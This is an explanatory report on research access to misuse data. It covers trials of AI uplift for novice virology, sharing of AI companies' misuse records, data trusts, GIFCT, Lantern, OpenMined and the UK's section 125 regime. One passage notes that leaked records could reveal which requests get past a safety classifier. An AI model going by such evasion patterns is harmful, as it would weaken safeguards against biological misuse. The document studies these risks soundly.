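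Early experiments tested how well volunteers could plan an attack or find information, without any laboratory work. In one by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, 15 teams of three tried to produce plans, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Chatbots made no significant difference. But RAND later added a team highly experienced with language models, and it scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. Walsh (2024) cites this as a sign that the choice of participants may matter more than access to a chatbot, and warns that planning is only one part of creating a weapon.

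*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to learn techniques involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers.

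Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no scientific instruction. Three of their five tasks formed the core of the process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The work was a proxy, like recognising rooms instead of abuse images, because the researchers could not ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

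| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: success rate assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: actual success rate | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Growing cells: actual success rate | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no significant difference to completing the core tasks. Participants with AI did better at growing cells, but chance could plausibly explain the gap (P = 0.059). They also got further on average, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

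Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent virologists in 2025, but weak evidence that it gave them no help. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

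The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The models have since improved. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance for its newest models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

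The trial produced better data than an AI company has in one respect. The researchers recorded participants' chats and searches, and they knew who succeeded in the laboratory. They could see that the models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in the DNA task. A company has its users' questions and the model's answers, but it rarely learns whether a user tried to follow those answers.

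But even a perfect trial, like tests of a model's safeguards, could not measure how often people attempt misuse. Hong and colleagues recruited every participant and paid them by the hour, so the researchers set the number of people trying. In the real world, that number depends on how many people want to cause harm, and on whether a chatbot makes the task seem easier or puts them off by refusing.

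Uncertainty about the number of serious attempts can matter more than the uncertainty in the trial. The upper end of the researchers' range for the effect of AI is about 3.5 times the lower end. If all anyone knew was that there were between 1 and 100 serious attempts a year, the upper end of that range would be 100 times the lower. A larger trial would narrow the range for the effect of AI but not the range for the number of attempts.

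### Whether more people should see the records

Walsh wrote in March 2024 that there had been no reported cases of biological misuse involving AI, and that this prevented researchers from evaluating the threat directly. Anthropic's five cases provide some of the missing evidence. The company says that, to its knowledge, no other private company had publicly shared such evidence.

Without such evidence, governments and companies may impose restrictions that slow vaccine research to stop attempts hardly anyone makes. Or they may relax safeguards because the novices in a trial failed, even as skilled scientists use the same models successfully. All five of Anthropic's cases involved working scientists, whom a trial with novices cannot represent.

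The counterargument is that every additional reader adds another chance of a leak, and a leak could help the people the research is meant to stop. The records may also show which requests get past a classifier. A leaked file could also harm innocent scientists by linking their names to suspected weapons research. Even a small chance of a leak is enough to justify strict limits, because a working answer about a pathogen could do catastrophic harm, whereas the harm from a leaked scam message is limited.

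Access would also reveal less than its supporters might hope. Suppose a researcher examined all of a company's records for a year and found no serious attempt. If attempts occur independently at a steady rate, the true average could still be as high as three a year, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes that the researcher would recognise every attempt, which the Anthropic cases make doubtful. Researchers would miss skilled users who hide their purpose, however many people read the files.

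The case against sharing the conversations themselves is therefore strong, but it doesn't justify withholding aggregate statistics. OpenAI could publish how many of the hundreds of users asked about pathogens and how many about poisons, how often the model refused, and how many cases it referred to the police. It could also report how often two experts, reading the same chat separately, agreed that the user was dangerous. None of these figures would contain an answer that could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI might need to round very small counts or delay publishing them, so that a user under investigation could not recognise their own case.

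Totals can't show, for example, whether OpenAI's reviewers mistook a serious user for a curious one. Somebody independent would have to read a sample of the chats, including some that the reviewers dismissed. A handful of people with biological expertise and security clearance could do this on the company's premises and take away only their ratings. This would expose the material to far fewer people than a research dataset would, but it would be independent only if the company could not choose the outside reviewers or the sample.

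## Data trusts and other independent intermediaries

One proposal is for a data trust, rather than the AI company, to choose outside reviewers. In English law, a trust separates control of an asset from the right to benefit from it. The owner transfers the asset to trustees, who must manage it for the beneficiaries. If a parent leaves a house in trust for a child, the trustees can let the house or sell it, but they can't keep the rent. The child can sue trustees who break their duties, and a court can replace them.

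These duties are stricter than those in an ordinary contract. A platform that signs an agreement with a university can act in its own interest as long as it keeps to the terms, but trustees have to put the beneficiaries first, even on matters the terms don't mention.

English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property, so it is uncertain whether people can put data into a trust the way they can a house. Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, propose putting people's legal rights over their data into the trust instead, such as the right to obtain a copy from a company. The Data Trusts Initiative (2021) describes a trust in which individuals pool these rights and trustees decide on their behalf how others may use the data. Trustees acting for a million Facebook users might have the bargaining power to seek better terms, which a single user lacks. Delacroix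 and Lawrence would hold the trustees to a duty of "undivided loyalty".

Others, such as the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, have used "data trust" more loosely, for any legal structure that puts data under independent stewardship. In 2019 the ODI published the results of three pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city services in Greenwich, London. The wildlife pilot came closest to misuse data, because its organisers looked at pooling images to train software that would help border officers recognise smuggled animals. The pilots were design exercises, and none produced a trust that held data. The ODI's legal advisers also doubted that trust law was the right tool.

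People still use the term "data trust" loosely. The ODI notes in *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* that people use one term for different approaches and different terms for the same one. Some specialists prefer a foundation, a body that owns assets itself. Channel Islands law requires a foundation to have a guardian, who could act as an independent steward of the data.

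### Whether a trust suits misuse data

No data trust in the legal sense appears to hold misuse data for research. One reason is that it is hard to say who the beneficiaries would be. In the motorbike scam, the records concern the buyer, the seller and perhaps a third person whose account the seller used to receive the money. The buyer wants investigators to see everything, the seller wants the records deleted, and the third person doesn't want to be mistaken for a fraudster. Trustees can't be loyal to all three, and their usual duty to treat beneficiaries fairly when interests conflict would mean giving weight to the seller's wish to hide a crime.

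Trustees could act only for victims. Ten thousand people who had lost money to scams could ask their banks and the platforms for their own payments and messages, and let a trust combine them. The trust could then follow many frauds from first contact to loss. But each victim's rights cover only that victim's data. The trustees would not learn who opened the scammer's account or where the money went next, and they would miss people who never realised they had been cheated or were too ashamed to join.

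Child abuse images fit the data trust model even less well. The police have never identified many of the victims, and trustees could commit a crime by holding the images.

A charitable trust would avoid the problem of choosing beneficiaries, because it can serve a public purpose, such as research into fraud, without naming anyone. However, a victim could not normally sue the trustees for disloyalty. In England, enforcement falls mainly to the Attorney General and the Charity Commission.

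Data holders also have little reason to give up their records. Someone who puts an asset in trust usually can't take it back unless the terms allow it. That restriction would have protected researchers when Twitter's new owner lost interest in sharing data about influence operations, but it would also make a cautious company refuse to take part. A company might agree if the law required it or if it got something useful in return. In the closest working equivalents, such as the Global Signal Exchange for fraud, members contribute clues about offenders and receive other members' clues in return.

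### The terrorist-content hash database

In late 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. In 2017 the four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which later became a separate non-profit and now runs the database. When a member removes an execution video, for example, it can add the file's hash and a label to the database so that other members can find copies on their own services.

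The database proved useful in March 2019, when a gunman livestreamed part of an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and shared hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions. Without the hashes, each company would have had to find the altered versions separately.

Companies control GIFCT through its board, which consists of member companies, while a committee of officials, academics and campaigners can only advise. GIFCT decides what kinds of content members may add to its database. Its criteria first covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which mostly covers Islamist organisations. GIFCT later widened the criteria to include material such as attackers' manifestos, partly to cover more of the far right.

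Outside researchers get reports with totals for each category of content. GIFCT also funds an academic network on extremism based at King's College London, but academics have no general right to search its hash database. They would learn little from the hashes alone, because GIFCT doesn't store the images and videos they were made from.

Human rights groups have criticised this secrecy, and the legal scholar Evelyn Douek has called such arrangements "content cartels". Companies that appear to make their own decisions may all rely on a list that no outsider can inspect, so one company's mistake can spread to many services. Such mistakes are easy to make with terrorist content because the same video may be propaganda when a member of an armed group posts it and evidence of a war crime when a journalist does. Archivists of the Syrian civil war have lost a lot of footage to platforms' removals,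 though it is unclear how much involved the shared database.

GIFCT replies that members don't have to delete content that matches a hash. They apply their own rules and can dispute a label. This answer works better for a large company with many reviewers than for a small one, which may delete every match. Publishing the hashes would let terrorists check whether an edited video would escape detection.

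That is a good reason to keep the list from the public, but it doesn't rule out an independent audit. If about 5% of the labels were wrong, an auditor would need a random sample of only about 1,800 items to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The companies that added the hashes would have to supply the original files, if they still had them.

### Lantern

Members of the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme can share clues, called signals, about people as well as files. If a gaming platform bans an adult for grooming a child and asking her to move to another app, it can share the adult's username or email address so the other company can investigate. In a pilot before Lantern's launch, the file-hosting service MEGA shared web addresses that helped Meta remove over 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. According to the Tech Coalition,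 companies had uploaded more than a million signals by the end of 2024, and Lantern contributed to action against about 102,000 accounts that year.

The Tech Coalition's members are technology companies. It vets firms that want to join Lantern, makes them sign an agreement and reviews whether they follow it. It has also run a pilot with payment firms, which may be able to see offenders paying for abuse. Academics have no comparable way to apply. The Tech Coalition helps fund research on online child abuse, but a grant doesn't include access to Lantern's signals.

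A mistake in Lantern can harm a person more than a wrong hash can, because an email address identifies someone. A person whom one company wrongly suspects of grooming could be investigated on several services without knowing why. The Tech Coalition replies that a signal is only a lead, which each company must check under its own rules before acting. It also commissioned a human rights assessment of the programme.

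The headline totals don't show how many leads were wrong. The companies could help outsiders estimate this, without naming any suspects, by publishing how many signals they checked, how many led to a ban, and how many of those bans they reversed on appeal.

### OpenMined and the Christchurch Call

While GIFCT and Lantern help companies find offenders, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried to help outside researchers study the companies. It worked with the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments on terrorist content that New Zealand and France launched with other governments and technology firms two months after the mosque attacks. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined announced a project to study what recommendation algorithms show people and how this might contribute to radicalisation.

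Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a video site recommended clips that it later removed as extremist. The company installs OpenMined's software, PySyft, alongside its data and gives the researcher a mock dataset with the same columns but invented values. The researcher writes a program that counts these recommendations by age group and tests it on the mock data. Company staff read the program, and if they approve it, it runs on the real records inside the company. The researcher receives only the table of counts.

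This is eyes-off analysis, as in Australia's Data Airlock, but a table of counts is much easier to check for private information than a trained model. The mock data also help the researcher avoid errors in the code, but they won't show that a column is half empty in the real records unless the company has copied that fault.

Elon Musk bought Twitter a month after the announcement. The first phase went ahead with LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Dailymotion, a French video site. Outside researchers ran approved queries on both companies' data without seeing the underlying records. The pilot tested the method successfully, but it was small and did not settle whether recommendations draw people towards extremism. LinkedIn, as a professional network, is also unlikely to provide the strongest evidence on that question.

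OpenMined supplied the software but had no authority over the companies, which took part voluntarily and approved the queries. They could therefore have refused a question with an embarrassing answer. The method would be more independent if a regulator or trustees approved the code and companies could object only for specified reasons, as in the EU's procedure for vetted researchers.

### The UK's unused power

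British ministers already have the power to create such an authority. The government first tried to improve access without compulsion. In January 2021 it launched the Online Safety Data Initiative, which looked for ways to give trusted organisations the data they needed to build safety tools. Five years later, DSIT reported that firms still struggled to get data from platforms, the government and the police. In its impact assessment for the new law, DSIT argued that the government had to step in because platforms had no obligation to share data with researchers.

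Section 125 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 20 August 2025, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that require online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. The Act doesn't oblige ministers to make these regulations, and it leaves most of the scheme's design to them. They can decide who may apply, on what grounds an application succeeds, what fees researchers and companies pay, and how appeals work. They can give the job of running the scheme to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, or set up a new body. Enforcement could include inspections, fines and criminal offences.

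The power is potentially wider than the EU's right of access to non-public data. It can cover any service that the Online Safety Act regulates, including those with far fewer than 45 million users. Research counts as independent unless it is carried out on behalf of a regulated service, so ministers could admit charities and journalists as well as universities. They could also limit the scheme to certain services, researchers or subjects.

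The power still has large gaps for misuse data. It doesn't cover banks or police forces as such, and it covers an AI company only for services that the Online Safety Act regulates. It also gives no defence to a researcher who receives abuse images.

The regulations can't require a company to break data protection law, but anyone deciding whether a disclosure would break that law must take the new duty to disclose into account. This should make it harder for platforms to use privacy as a general excuse. Before making the regulations, ministers must consult Ofcom, the Information Commissioner and representatives of researchers and online services. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set.

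### Ofcom's options for an intermediary

Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (July 2025) sets out the evidence for a possible scheme, drawing on 39 responses to a public call for evidence, roundtables with researchers, and meetings with companies and public bodies. The cheapest option it describes is clearer guidance on what the law already permits, such as scraping for research and donations of personal data. This would do little to open up non-public records, and researchers would still have to pay to collect the data themselves.

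The second option is to require platforms to run access schemes under rules that a regulator enforces. The third is to put an independent intermediary between platforms and researchers. Ofcom describes three versions of the intermediary, which the table compares with direct access.

| Model | Who approves researchers | Who holds the data | What researchers can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access, no intermediary | The platform | The platform | Types of data fixed in advance |
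| Direct access intermediary | The intermediary | The platform | Much the same data as under direct access |
| Notice to service intermediary | The intermediary | The platform | Specific datasets they request, including private data |
| Repository intermediary | The intermediary | The intermediary, or platforms connected to its portal | Data the repository hosts or can reach, possibly including data unavailable under direct access |

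A researcher studying how a platform handles scam adverts would probably do best with the notice model, which resembles the EU's procedure. They could ask for a random sample of adverts that the platform's classifier had scored but not removed. A dataset designed in advance is unlikely to include such a sample, and a platform would have little reason to offer it. But a tailored request takes time to assess, and either side may dispute it.

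A repository would be more useful for research on influence operations because it could copy posts before a platform deleted them. It could also keep old versions of a dataset, so that other scientists could repeat a study after the platform had changed its records. But a central store of deleted posts and private information would tempt hackers. It would also keep material that some innocent users had chosen to delete, so the intermediary would need strict rules on how long to hold it.

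Ofcom expects an intermediary to build trust and settle disputes between researchers and companies, but warns that it would be expensive and require scarce expertise. Ofcom is not sure that any existing authority has the right skills. It concludes that no single model will meet every need and that the government could combine several. None of these models is a data trust in Delacroix and Lawrence's sense, because the people whose data is shared would not pool their rights or choose who exercised them.

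### The Taskforce's recommendations

Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, set up the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce in July 2025 to help shape the British scheme. Its leaders were Amy Orben, who studies digital technology and mental health at the University of Cambridge, and Katharine Dommett, a professor of digital politics at the University of Sheffield. The Taskforce has no regulatory powers. Its terms of reference, in Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce*, commit it to campaigning for better access, so it is not a neutral judge of how much access there should be. The Taskforce recommends data donation as one route to access, and one of its core members, David Zendle, directs a data donation service that belongs to Smart Data Research UK.

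In June 2026 the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce asked ministers for a timetable and made seven recommendations in *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026). They include a secure repository, a legal right to request data, similar to the EU's, and official guidance on scraping and data donation. Another would require platforms to supply complete data with consistent definitions of each variable. This would give researchers grounds to complain about faults such as the omission of half of Facebook's US users, though someone would still have to notice them.

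The Taskforce published its final report on 9 September. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) describes three routes that the Taskforce wants to develop together, the most significant of which is an independent intermediary with legal powers. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), by the report's lead author, explains how each route would develop in stages.

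| Route | First steps | Later steps | Main limit for research on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Clearer guidance for public-interest research | A safe harbour in law | Misses private and deleted material |
| Data donation | Clearer, standard procedures | Better ways to delegate requests and get redress, then continuous donation | Offenders won't donate evidence |
| Statutory intermediary | Legal and governance foundations, and lessons from existing bodies | The intermediary itself | Takes years to build and depends on ministers |

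Data donation would work more like a data trust if people could more easily delegate their data requests. A fraud victim could let an organisation collect records from several platforms, instead of downloading and sending each file. But the organisation would have a trustee's duty of loyalty only if the law or its own rules imposed one.

The Taskforce also wants a legal defence fund for researchers whom platforms threaten or sue. This could matter as much as a formal right of access. Large universities have lawyers who can advise on a scraping project, but a small charity may give up after one letter threatening legal action. Boutopoulou warns that a right to data has limited value if only a few well-resourced researchers can use it. The Taskforce still sees an important role for platforms' own APIs in studies that need real-time data.

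The case studies in the June paper concern population health, young people's mental health and elections. In one, a researcher from Born in Bradford, a long-running health study, explains that asking children how long they spend online each day reveals nothing about what they see there. Donated data could help show what they see. An intermediary designed mainly for such studies would need stronger security to handle flagged chats about pathogens, and separate legal powers to work with abuse images or bank records.

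### The government's response

The government has promised to consult on the regulations but has been slow to do so. On 30 March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament that no consultation had yet appeared and that officials were still designing the framework with Ofcom, researchers and companies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). In June the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce complained that there was still no plan to carry out Ofcom's recommendations, almost a year after Ofcom published them. Boutopoulou still described the consultation as "forthcoming" on 8 September. Smart Data Research UK welcomed the final report, but it commissioned the work and doesn't speak for ministers.

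Also on 8 September, Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, promised a law requiring major technology companies to build protections for children into their devices. She did not mention researchers' access to data in her opening statement, recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). The statement was about nude images of children, so the omission doesn't mean the government has dropped the idea of giving researchers access. Independent researchers will need data to find out whether the new protections work.

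The delay may help, because British officials can learn from the EU's difficulties. Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, an industry-side commentary, calls the EU's process "fraught" and notes that the British power could cover a very broad range of subjects. A scheme with shared secure enclaves and clear standards of evidence would avoid some of the problems that caused the Dutch team's application for TikTok data to fail.

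Platforms may also fight the British scheme in court. In October 2026, Meta, TikTok and X challenged Ofcom's requests for detailed figures on content moderation (Hutchinson, 2026, *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures*). The companies called the demands "extremely onerous" and asked a London court to strike them down, according to Law360's *Ofcom Data Demand Exceeds Its Powers, Tech Giants Say*. The case concerns Ofcom's power to gather information, so it won't decide what researchers can obtain under section 125. But companies that refuse to give such figures to their regulator are unlikely to give academics more sensitive records without a similar dispute.
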